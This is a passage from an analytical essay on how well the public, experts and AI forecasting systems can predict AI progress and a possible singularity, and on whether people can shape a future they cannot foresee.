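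Part of the gap may exist because the two groups were asked about different jobs. On average, American workers expect AI to be able to do 28 percent of their working hours by 2030, and the staff expect 75 percent. The staff were asked about jobs at an AI company, many of which consist of writing code, while the workers include nurses, cooks and electricians, so both averages could turn out to be right.

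Sacher and colleagues found that people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and that this link is about equally strong among the public and the staff. This suggests that the two groups reason about jobs in much the same way but start from different expectations of AI. Both could still be making the same mistake, because a machine that does half of someone's tasks might put that person out of work or make their work more valuable.

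The researchers also ran each person's answers through Anthropic's model of the economy. The median adult's answers implied that the American economy would grow by 5.4 percent in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1 percent. Even the lower figure is more than twice the usual rate. Few of those adults would probably have given such a high number if asked directly. The figure combines the public's beliefs about AI with Anthropic's beliefs about how an economy works.

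### Forecasts, hopes and fears

Many polls about AI don't ask for forecasts, which later events could show to be right or wrong. Anthropic's Public Record survey asked 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 about their hopes for AI, such as cures for diseases, and their fears, such as lost jobs. Fear is a poor guide to what people expect. Someone who fears a plane crash may still board the plane because they think a crash is very unlikely.

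A new monthly index from the news site Axios and the polling firm CivicScience mixes both kinds of question. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports its first results, from more than 7,300 adults in October 2026. The overall score was 41.8 out of 100, which is negative on balance. The score combines six measures, including support for new data centers, so no future event could confirm or refute it.

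Two of the six are close to forecasts. Positive answers about economic growth outnumbered negative ones by 10 percentage points, while negative answers about whether AI will create jobs outnumbered positive ones by 30.4 points. These expectations are consistent with each other. If each worker produced 5 percent more and employment fell by 2 percent, output would still rise by about 3 percent (1.05 × 0.98 ≈ 1.03). But the poll includes no dates or amounts, so optimists and pessimists could both claim to have been right if growth rose by a tenth of a point.

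Questions about whether AI's impact will be "positive" are harder still to interpret, because the answers depend on values as well as expectations. Two people may both expect AI to do most office work by 2040, but one may look forward to it while the other dreads it. In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 17 percent of American adults and 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next 20 years. Robert Wiblin's summary of his interview with Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, describes a "night and day" gap between the public and AI insiders. People were willing to use AI for daily chores but worried that it would erode human abilities and that nobody could control it.

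When LEAP asked a similar question in 2026, 57.5 percent of its experts expected a positive impact, almost the same share as in Pew's survey. But 42 percent of LEAP's public did too, compared with 17 percent of Pew's. American opinion probably didn't become that much more favorable in two years, since most of the measures in the October index were negative. LEAP's engaged volunteers may be unusually friendly to technology, or the two surveys may have offered different answer choices. The gap between the public and experts was 39 points in Pew's survey and 15.5 in LEAP's, so neither figure is a reliable measure of their disagreement.

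### Why people underestimate fast growth

If the public and Anthropic's staff agree about what AI can do now but disagree about 2030, one possible reason is that people find fast growth hard to extrapolate. Psychologists and economists call this exponential growth bias, the tendency to treat growth by a constant factor as if it were closer to growth by a constant amount.

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people numbers or graphs that rose exponentially and asked them to continue the series by intuition. In one series, an imaginary pollution index was 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years later the index would be about 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give estimates below a tenth of the correct value, which here would mean below 2,200. Explaining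 exponential growth beforehand did not improve their answers.

In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found the same bias in decisions about money. They used a national survey that asked Americans to imagine buying furniture for $1,000 in 12 monthly installments, then estimate the total they would pay and the interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to pay $1,200 may divide the extra $200 by the price and answer 20 percent. The real rate is about 35 percent, because the buyer pays off part of the loan every month and owes the full $1,000 only at the start. About 98 percent of respondents gave a rate that was too low. Households with a stronger bias also borrowed more and saved less.

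The table shows how the same mistake would affect a forecast about AI. One column doubles every four months, and the other adds the starting amount every four months.

| Months from now | Doubling | Adding the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 16 | 16 | 5 |
| 20 | 32 | 6 |
| 24 | 64 | 7 |

The two columns are indistinguishable after four months. After two years, the first has grown 64-fold and the second 7-fold. Starting from a task that takes a person three hours today, the first column reaches 192 hours and the second reaches 21.

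LEAP's forecasts of software tasks show a somewhat similar pattern. When the eighth wave began, AI could do tasks of 1.5 hours. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was three hours, close to the other groups' forecasts, and a model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The groups differed much more about when AI would reach eight hours, which the public expected in 2037. Going from three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, so the public's forecasts imply that task length will double in eight months to reach three hours, then take about seven years per doubling. If task length doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April 2026, AI would go from three hours to eight in less than six months.

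This suggests, but doesn't prove, that growth bias caused the public's answer. The two medians come from separate questions and may reflect different respondents' answers. Some respondents may have expected the trend to stop, as von Foerster's population curve did, and many had probably never thought about task length. The experts also expected a sharp slowdown, with a doubling roughly every three years, so whatever caused the error did not affect only the public.

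Growth bias also explains little about forecasts of AI's effects, because quantities such as employment do not grow exponentially.

### What a crowd can correct

The best argument for taking the public's predictions seriously is that a crowd can be accurate even if its members are not. In *Vox Populi* (1907), the statistician Francis Galton examined 787 guesses from visitors to a livestock fair who had paid to guess how much meat an ox would yield. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox yielded 1,198. Some people guessed too high and others too low, so most of their errors canceled out.

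Averaging can't remove an error that everybody shares. If n people make independent guesses, the expected squared error of their average is

b² + s²/n

where b is the error they share and s is the typical spread of individual guesses around the group's center. Suppose the right answer is 20, but guesses center on 12 with a typical spread of 10. The shared error is then 8. A single person will typically be off by √(64 + 100), or about 12.8. The average of 1,400 people will be off by √(64 + 0.07), or about 8.0, and adding another million people would hardly change that. At Galton's fair the shared error was close to zero, because many visitors knew cattle and they had the ox in front of them. If most people underestimate exponential growth, a larger poll will only give a more precise measurement of their mistake.

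The 2022 forecasting tournament offers a rough test of the public's accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, a typical member of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. The most and least accurate groups of experts and superforecasters differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, about a tenth as much.

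Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised their accuracy by about one standard deviation. If it helped the public as much, the public's median forecast would still be about 0.8 standard deviations less accurate than a typical participant's, or around the 21st percentile of participants. It might help the public more, since inexperienced people probably make more random errors, but the gain would have to be almost twice as large for the public's median to match a single typical participant.

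### What people know about their own lives

Crowds predict better when each member has private information. Pollsters usually ask people how they intend to vote, but they can also ask who people think will win. *Forecasting elections*, published by the Brookings Institution, explains that the second question may be more informative because each answer can draw on information about several voters. Respondents know their own intentions, and they may also know how their friends and family plan to vote, how likely those people are to turn out and whether they might change their minds.

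The method works well for American presidential elections. PollyVote's *US 2024 -> Expectations* reports that forecasts based on these expectations had 51 percent less error than forecasts from polls, and 6 percent less than prediction markets, where people bet on the result. The raw answers are not forecasts of the vote, however. Researchers have to convert them with an equation estimated from past elections:

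V = 41.4 + 15.9 × E

Here E is the fraction of respondents who expect the governing party's candidate to win, and V is that party's predicted percentage of the two-party vote. If 80 percent expect a win, the equation predicts 54.1 percent of the vote. Andreas Graefe, who developed the method, first estimated the equation from 217 surveys between 1932 and 2012. Researchers can't estimate a similar equation for advanced AI, because there are no past cases in which to compare the public's expectations with what happened.

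People have private information relevant to AI. A nurse knows which parts of a shift are paperwork and which require lifting a patient. An office worker may know that nobody in the department uses the expensive software the company bought last year. Parents know whether they would let a driverless car take their children to school. These facts affect how quickly people adopt AI, and experts who know what AI can do may not know them.

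So far, there is little evidence that this knowledge makes the public's forecasts of adoption more accurate. In LEAP's early waves, the median member of the public expected generative AI to assist with 10 percent of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4.1 percent in November 2024, while the median expert expected 18 percent. Todd gives 5.7 percent as the share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025. If the two measures are comparable, the share has grown by about 1.5 points a year, and at that rate it would reach about 13 percent by the end of 2030, which is above the public's forecast. The public's forecast could still turn out closer than the experts', because companies may have adopted the easiest uses first, which would slow later growth.

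People also know mostly how their own work is done now. A travel agent in 1995 could have described every part of the job accurately without foreseeing that customers would book their own flights online. This knowledge is most useful for predicting the next year or two, when most jobs will still be much as they are today.

Experts gave low probabilities to the AI results of 2025, and AI has already surpassed some of their median forecasts for 2030. The public usually underestimated progress by even more, so the experts' errors are not a strong reason to trust the public instead. Because both groups erred in the same direction, the experts' poor record is a reason to expect larger surprises than either group does.

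### Is the system already unpredictable for most people?

In his 1998 comments on Vinge, Alexander Chislenko argued that no one had a relevant model of how modern civilization develops, and that most people had never tried to understand where it was heading. He concluded that "for most people, this Singularity point has already arrived". He thought more and smarter machines would confuse them about as much as the present did, and would only change faster.

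Taken literally, the remark means that most people can't forecast technology and its effects better than chance, which is too pessimistic about the near future. In spring 2026, LEAP's public expected the length of software tasks to double by the end of the year. The experts' forecast was almost the same, and all three groups were right to expect a large increase. The public's agreement with Anthropic's staff about today's AI is also evidence against the idea that most people find the present incomprehensible. The educated public's low score in the 2022 tournament shows that they forecast worse than specialists, which doesn't mean that they did no better than chance.

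Chislenko was closer to the truth about longer periods. The public expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks nine years later than superforecasters do, and few members of the public foresaw how soon AI would master FrontierMath. The public's estimate of AI's eventual impact hardly changed over nine months, while the superforecasters' estimate rose noticeably. We would expect this if people can't tell which news about AI matters, although some may have seen no reason to change their minds.

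His remark applies to experts almost as much as to everyone else when they predict AI's effects on society. Neither group has a record of forecasting large changes in employment, friendship or economic growth caused by AI, because AI has not yet caused changes large enough to test such forecasts. Most people are still willing to guess. At least 79 percent of the adults in Anthropic's August survey chose an answer other than "don't know" to each question, including questions about what AI will be able to do in 2030.

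## Can AI forecasters see further than people?

A prediction horizon depends on the observer and their methods, so a better observer might push it back. In 2026, AI systems became about as accurate as the best human forecasters on short-range questions. If that accuracy carried over to long-range, unfamiliar questions, people could use AI to learn things about the world after a singularity that they could never work out themselves.

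### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters combine a general AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, with a program that guides it through research steps. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, described asking one from FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three helper agents and read 16 websites. Its answer of 7 percent took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. The reasons it gave included the more than 200 viruses that cause colds and the failure of 50 years of work on vaccines.

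Metaculus runs much simpler bots as a baseline. Each one gives a model the question, the rules for settling it and a summary of recent news. Before stating a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. Metaculus says it also reminds the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible for a question about next spring, but it would lead to bad forecasts if discovery sped up a hundredfold.

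More elaborate systems run many forecasts and combine them. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability. Combining forecasts cancels random errors but not shared ones, and AI models share many errors because they are trained on much the same text.

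Many designers also adjust the system's final forecast using its track record. If events that a system rated at 80 percent have happened 90 percent of the time, the correction moves its later 80 percent forecasts closer to 90. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's research, reports that this correction lowered bots' average Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. A good research routine helped about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. The correction requires a record of similar questions, which nobody has for the distant future.

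### The results of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench. Some of its questions come from data series, such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Epoch AI notes that models cannot have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows them yet. Different forecasters answer different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for the difficulty of the questions.

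In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still more accurate than the best AI model, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101. The trend projected parity in about November 2026. In July 2026, a few months earlier than projected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, there would be a 41 percent chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the chance was 14 to 16 percent.

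*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives more recent scores on ForecastBench's index, where 100 is perfect. The last column shows the equivalent Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialized AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| AI models without special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |
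| Someone who always says 50 percent | 50 | 0.25 |

The Metaculus Cup is an open tournament in which people and bots compete. *British AI beats human experts in contest to predict future* (Booth, 2025) reported that ManticAI, a British company's system, came eighth in summer 2025. In spring 2026 a system from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), whose author works with Preseen, gives the standings of the summer Cup on 20 August, before it had finished. A bot led with 661 points, the best human had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places.

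These rankings make the bots look better than they are, because many people answer only a few questions. One of Metaculus's simple bots placed 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup, but it also placed 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, and a team of the ten best bots. Both teams answer the same questions, and the bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. A negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

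| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest gap between the Pros and the bots was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

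### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that ForecastBench's human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, which are more accurate. The company's Warren Hatch adds that today's AI systems have answered none of the questions the superforecasters answered. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch invited the leading AI companies to a contest with the same questions, starting time and rules for everyone.

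Metaculus's comparison already meets most of those conditions. Hatch correctly objects that Metaculus's Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters. But the Pros answered new questions every season, so an outdated baseline can't explain why the bots nearly caught up with them.

Good Judgment's objection about copying is stronger. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for its market questions, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A forecaster can therefore do very well on these questions while adding almost nothing to what the traders already know. Most questions about a singularity have no market price to copy.

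Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on American interest rate decisions but relied heavily on market prices. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100 percent, market prices implied a probability in the low 90s, and the AI's forecast had dipped below 90. This is weak evidence that the superforecasters had better judgment, because on a single question the difference between 100 and 92 percent changes the Brier score by only 0.0064.

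### What the tests leave out

Nearly all of these questions resolve within months. Metaculus's spring tournament covered events between January and May 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* noted early that year that ForecastBench's longer-range questions were still unresolved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as unknown whether good calibration on short-term, precise questions extends to vague and distant ones. Today's AI forecasters are far less than ten years old, so nobody can have scored them on ten-year questions.

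A current model's training data covers the years between 2016 and 2026, and the model can't reliably ignore that information if researchers try to save time by asking it to forecast 2026 from the standpoint of 2016. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52 percent gap in Brier scores when models had to simulate ignorance of the outcome. A model trained only on text from before 2016 would avoid this problem, but it would be a different and probably weaker forecaster than the one people want to test.

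In another study that the synthesis cites, models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5 percent over four years as their training data went out of date. Searching for recent news reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Models would presumably go out of date sooner if the world changed faster.

Alexander's question about colds produced one of the few long-range forecasts that he could at least compare with others. FutureSearch's system gave a 7 percent chance that colds would be halved by 2040, Preseen's system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. Their agreement is reassuring, but all three may have relied on the same evidence and made the same mistake. In its explanation, FutureSearch's system described halving colds as extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that transformative AI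 arrives early enough to affect colds by 2040. The 7 percent forecast would then imply that such AI has at most a 14 percent chance of halving them. There may be good reasons for an estimate that low, or the forecast may mostly leave out the possibility of transformative AI.

AI forecasters have also done badly at predicting AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI's AI solved one in September. In November, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that an Anthropic mathematician had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems, found while working with Claude.

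AI is also unproven at conditional forecasting, or estimating the chance of an outcome if some other event occurs. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what causes what. Suppose a country has a 50 percent chance of a slump before an election. The opposition wins 75 percent of the time after a slump and 25 percent of the time otherwise. Whoever wins, the economy is bad the following year 80 percent of the time after a slump and 20 percent of the time otherwise. The correct forecast of a bad economy is then 65 percent if the opposition wins and 35 percent if it loses, even though the election result does not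 affect the economy.

An AI system could consider the slump and many other factors, because it can estimate far more combinations than people have time for. The institute is testing this idea in Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the outcomes differ, which they can't do with a real country.

It is also unclear how much AI could improve on human forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets on sports and film revenues beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 percent. Perhaps little of what the models missed was predictable. The essay's rough estimates, based partly on how far chess programs have surpassed people, are more optimistic. By these estimates, if a market of skilled human forecasters gave 50 percent to an event that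 was going to happen, the best possible AI would on average give it between 54 and 62 percent. That would be valuable to anyone making many decisions, but individual outcomes would still be uncertain.

### A horizon that moves with the observer

Alexander Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon implies an observer and keeps moving as the observer approaches. In the same 1998 collection, Damien Sullivan argued similarly that progress looks bewildering to anyone who imagines watching it while standing still, just as a chimpanzee would have been bewildered by early humans taking over its habitat. But people at the forefront of technology keep revising their ideas, and Sullivan found it implausible that they would be unable to follow changes they were causing. AI forecasters give his argument new support, because people can now use them to improve their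 foresight without waiting for their brains to improve.

AI also makes the world harder to forecast. Soto, a writer on LessWrong, explains this by comparing a rock with a block of computer chips. The rock is easier to predict because the final state of the chips depends on a great deal of computation, which a forecaster has to repeat or approximate. As people fill the world with thinking machines, more of what happens will depend on computation.

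In Soto's view, what matters is how many changes people can foresee, rather than how many years. If everyone's thinking sped up equally, a forecaster might still foresee as many changes as before. The trouble comes when the forecaster's share of all the thinking in the world shrinks. As a simple model, suppose that the horizon is proportional to

A / W

where A is the forecaster's computing power and W is the world's. A forecaster who can see five years ahead gets ten times as much computing power while the world's grows a hundredfold. The horizon then shrinks to six months, even though the forecaster has become much better. People who keep thinking at human speed lose ground even faster, and so would a person running as software if others built new machines more quickly.

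Keeping the same share might not be enough either. Soto suggests that predicting ten times as much computation may take more than ten times as much computing power, because the parts of that computation could interact in new ways. Forecasts are one source of such interactions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) lists reflexivity, in which a forecast changes the outcome, among the risks of AI forecasting. If depositors read that a bank will probably fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If thousands of AI forecasters acted on one another's predictions, each would have to predict the others.

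Soto's argument works best for details that depend on what the machines compute. A forecaster can know how much electricity a chip will use, or that a working calculator will multiply correctly, without repeating the calculations. A million copies of one program doing the same task are also little harder to predict than a single copy. The share of computation is therefore a reasonable measure of how hard it would be to follow competition among many different machines, but a poor measure of how well people could predict physical limits or the goals of a dominant superintelligence.

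### Relying on a forecast nobody can check

If an AI could predict far enough ahead and people could not, they would have to trust its forecasts without understanding the basis for them. People already do this with weather forecasts. Someone who carries an umbrella because a weather service forecasts an 80 percent chance of rain has made a useful prediction without understanding the atmosphere, by relying on the service's record on thousands of earlier days.

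An AI's forecast for 2060 is backed by no record of accuracy at that range. People who adopt it are assuming that a system that is accurate about next month is also accurate about the distant future. If they are right, they will have predicted something in the sense of doing better than chance, but they can't know beforehand that they have good grounds for the prediction.

People can check AI forecasts in some ways before the outcome is known. If an AI gives an irreversible event a 10 percent chance of happening by 2050 and a 7 percent chance by 2060, at least one of those forecasts must be wrong. But forecasts can be consistent and still all be wrong. People can also read the AI's reasons, and *The near term potential of AI forecasting* argues that public forecasts need reasoning good enough to change the minds of people with a lot at stake. But Harford warns that AI models, like human experts,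 are good at justifying themselves plausibly. He adds that people who receive only the number miss the thinking that makes forecasting valuable.

Harford also quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that the only sure way to know where people will be tomorrow is to make them be there. An AI that ran a country's power grid might forecast next week's blackouts perfectly because it decided which districts lost power. The forecast would help residents prepare, but it would be a schedule of the AI's own decisions.

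## Can people shape a future they cannot predict?

An AI in charge of a power grid can decide whether blackouts happen instead of only predicting them, and some people have proposed treating the whole future the same way. They think people who cannot foresee a singularity can still help decide what it will be like, and so should spend less effort on forecasting and more on building the world they want.

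### Inventing the future

The physicist Dennis Gabor gave an early version of this view in *Inventing the Future* (1963): "The future cannot be predicted, but futures can be invented." Quote Investigator (2012) traced the saying to him and quotes the surrounding passage. Gabor thought that rational thinking, even with the help of computers, could only "map out the probability space as it appears at the present", and that inventions keep enlarging that space. He meant that people cannot know which future will come. A map of probabilities is still a prediction if it is more accurate than treating every future as equally likely, and an inventor needs such a map to decide what is worth inventing.

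In 1971 the computer scientist Alan Kay said, "The best way to predict the future is to invent it." He worked at PARC, the California research laboratory of the copier company Xerox, and was losing patience with executives who kept asking what was going to happen to them. *Predicting the future*, a talk Kay published in 1989, also tells the story of the company's first plain-paper copier. Its makers offered the machine to IBM in the 1950s, and IBM hired consultants to study the market for 18 months. They concluded that there wasn't one, because people made too few copies and the new process cost more than ten times as much per copy as the old one. But they had measured how much people copied when copying was inconvenient. IBM turned down the machine, which went on to make Xerox rich.

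Kay's slogan works best for inventors who control what happens to their inventions, and few do. PARC's researchers built personal computers with overlapping windows, but Apple made far more money from the idea than Xerox did. In *Is the Best Way to Predict the Future to Invent It?*, Kay (1998) complained that people repeatedly reject useful new ideas before grudgingly accepting them. Gabor developed holography in 1947 to sharpen electron microscope images, but most people now know it from the shiny patches on credit cards.

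The designer Don Norman therefore calls Gabor's saying false. *You can’t predict the future by inventing it* proposes a law that inventions can change the future but nobody can predict their long-term impact. This law is too strong, since Kay correctly expected people to want computers of their own. But Norman is right that changing the future is easier than shaping it. An invention will probably change something even if nobody foresees its effects, whereas shaping the future requires at least a rough idea of what those effects will be.

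The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes 12 possible futures with superintelligence, from rule by a benevolent AI to human self-destruction. His *Superintelligence survey* (2017) asked readers which they preferred, and 14,866 people had answered when he published the results. He argues that people should ask what they want to happen, rather than passively asking what will happen as if the future were already settled. In a passage quoted in Reading the Markets' *Tegmark, Life 3.0* (2017), he reasons that if people build a superior civilization, they will have had great influence over the outcome through the way they created the AI. In an interview, Future of Life Institute's *Life 3.0* (2017), he said that all that matters is what people can do today to "increase the chances of things going well". Identifying those actions requires forecasting how they would change the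 probabilities.

Yudkowsky, who wanted a singularity as soon as possible in 1998, had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005". He explained that the date was a target, not a prediction, because the singularity would come when people made it. But his reason for wanting a singularity was itself a prediction. He admitted that he couldn't model what would come afterward, yet he was confident that superintelligent beings would be better than people at working out what is good and more likely to act on it. When he later gave up that belief, he began trying to stop superintelligent AI instead of hurrying it, and he became one of the best-known people warning that it would kill everyone.

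### Bostrom's objection

In the same 1998 exchange, Bostrom argued that people who believed in strong unpredictability would lose their motive for steering toward a good singularity, because they could not anticipate how anything they did now would affect the world afterward.

His argument has four steps when written out in full:

1. A person has a reason to choose one action over another for the sake of the world after a singularity only if there are grounds for thinking that it makes a good outcome more likely.
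2. Anyone with such grounds knows something useful about that world.
3. If strong unpredictability is true, nobody can know anything useful about it.
4. Therefore, if strong unpredictability is true, nobody has a reason of this kind to choose one action over another.

For example, a company might be deciding whether to test its AI for hostility to people before letting it design its own successors. If strong unpredictability were true, the company would have to consider a good outcome equally likely with and without the tests. It would also have no reason to expect a better outcome from keeping the AI away from a dictator. Tegmark's readers could still say which of the 12 futures they liked best, but they would have no reason to think that anything they did would make it more likely.

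People would still have other reasons to act. They could try to prevent a war over computer chips in the years before the singularity. They could refuse to build a superintelligence without the public's consent because they thought building one that way was wrong whatever the outcome. Someone who enjoys life now and dislikes risk might want to delay the singularity to have ten familiar years instead of ten completely unknown ones. But none of these reasons would help anyone make the world after a singularity better.

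Bostrom's argument shows that nobody can consistently accept strong unpredictability and also hope to steer the future. It does not show that strong unpredictability is false, since an unwelcome conclusion can be true. Shannon's proof about ciphers does refute strong unpredictability, and it also provides a very small example of steering. A superintelligence is much less likely to ever read a properly encrypted letter if someone destroys the only key than if they leave the key in a drawer.

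### A difference between two forecasts

Shaping the future takes much less foresight than calling the outcome. It takes a difference between two conditional forecasts:

D = P(good outcome if people act) − P(good outcome if they don't)

If the chance of a good outcome is 50 percent whatever anyone does, D is zero and there is no reason to act. If a safety measure would raise the chance to 52 percent, there is a reason to act, even though nobody can reliably predict the outcome. A forecaster who correctly gives the chance as 52 percent will have an average Brier score of 0.2496, which shows almost no more skill than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. Yet if 50 worlds adopted the safety measure, on average one more of them would have a good outcome. Someone who goes by expected value should be willing to give up to 2 percent of the difference in value between the two outcomes to adopt it.

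| Chance of a good outcome without the action | With the action | Can a forecaster call the outcome? | Is there a reason to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | No | No |
| 50% | 52% | No | Yes, if the cost is low enough |
| 99% | 99% | Yes | No |
| 10% | 90% | Yes, after learning whether people act | Yes, a strong one |

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Tarsney (2019) calls forecasts of the difference an action will make practical predictions. He can confidently predict that the observable universe will contain more than 100 stars in a billion years, but this can't guide his actions because he can't affect the outcome. He can also point a laser at the sky and predict that in a billion years some light will be crossing a distant region of space because he did. That prediction is practical but concerns something unimportant, and to shape the future people need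 practical predictions about things that matter.

People can sometimes know that an action makes an outcome more likely without knowing how likely the outcome is. A driver knows that a seat belt improves her chance of surviving a trip, even if she has no idea how dangerous the road is. Two people who put the risk of extinction from AI at 1 percent and 30 percent could agree that a particular measure would lower it. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the estimates are unreliable therefore weakens the case for cheap measures less than the case for expensive ones, which depends more on how much they reduce the risk.

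However, shaping the future requires some ability to predict it. If the forecasts for two different actions differ, they can't both give every outcome equal probability. Anyone with good grounds for the difference has therefore done better than chance on at least one question about the world after a singularity.

Experiments also cannot establish that a measure slightly changes the probability of an outcome. Researchers would need about 9,800 trials with the measure and 9,800 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 52 percent at the usual standard of statistical significance, but a singularity would happen only once. The evidence therefore has to come from theory, weaker AI systems and comparable cases. It also has to show that the measure causes the difference, which accurate forecasts of the outcome with and without the measure may not do.

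### Cluelessness

Long before anyone wrote about a singularity, philosophers doubted that people could foresee such differences far into the future. In 1903 G. E. Moore wrote that no rational choice relies on forecasts that go beyond "a few centuries at most". In 2000 James Lenman used a similar doubt against consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* summarizes his objection as the claim that we are almost entirely clueless about the actual consequences of what we do. In Lenman's example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman out of pity, and one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler.

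Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, replied that many cases like this are unproblematic. Helping an old woman across the road might somehow lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might leaving her on the curb, and no one has any reason to think one story more likely than the other. If the help is worth 1 and its distant effects are equally likely to be worth plus or minus a million, its expected value is

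1 + 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 1

The passer-by should therefore help. The possible distant effects cancel out in the forecast, even though only one of them will happen. Greaves calls this situation simple cluelessness.

She is more worried about complex cluelessness, in which the reasons for and against an action are not symmetrical, and people can't tell which are stronger. Research on making AI obey instructions is a plausible example. It could prevent a disaster, but it could also make companies confident enough to build dangerous systems sooner, or let a dictator replace soldiers who might have refused his orders. There is separate evidence for each effect, so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

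A researcher in this position might think the work could change the chance of a good outcome by anything from −1 to +3 percentage points. Under standard decision theory, the researcher should weight the possibilities and take the average. If the weights are equal, the average is +1 and the work is worth doing. But the researcher may find equal weights arbitrary, and other reasonable weights could make the average negative. Some philosophers represent this state of mind with a range of probabilities, called an imprecise credence, instead of a single number. *Simplifying cluelessness* (Trammell, 2019) argues that the problem arises whether or not one accepts imprecise credences, and that the standard tools cannot handle it.

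*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails, which would mean the objection applies even to the simple cases. The worry is serious because an act's possible long-term effects may rarely mirror each other exactly. A woman who crosses the road safely is a little more likely to vote and to visit her grandchildren, and someone could describe how each of these might affect the distant future. The imbalance is surely tiny, but if the stakes in that future are large enough, it could still outweigh the benefit of helping her cross.

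Even so, cluelessness is not total. Hardly anyone seriously argues that training a powerful AI to hate people would improve the world after a singularity, so people can rank at least that action against not doing it. Complex cluelessness is most troublesome for choices that informed people disagree about, such as whether to slow AI development or publish a model's weights.

### How long an effect lasts

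A difference that people correctly foresee may still fade. In Tarsney's model, an action makes some valuable state of the world, such as the existence of a civilization, more likely at a starting date. Later events can then wipe out the difference in two ways. A war might destroy the civilization that the action saved, or another intelligent species might evolve where the action had failed and people had died out. After either event, it no longer matters what anyone did at the start. If such events come at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that the effect survives for t years is

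e^(−rt)

| Years | r = 0.01 | r = 0.001 | r = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.0045% | 37% | 90% |
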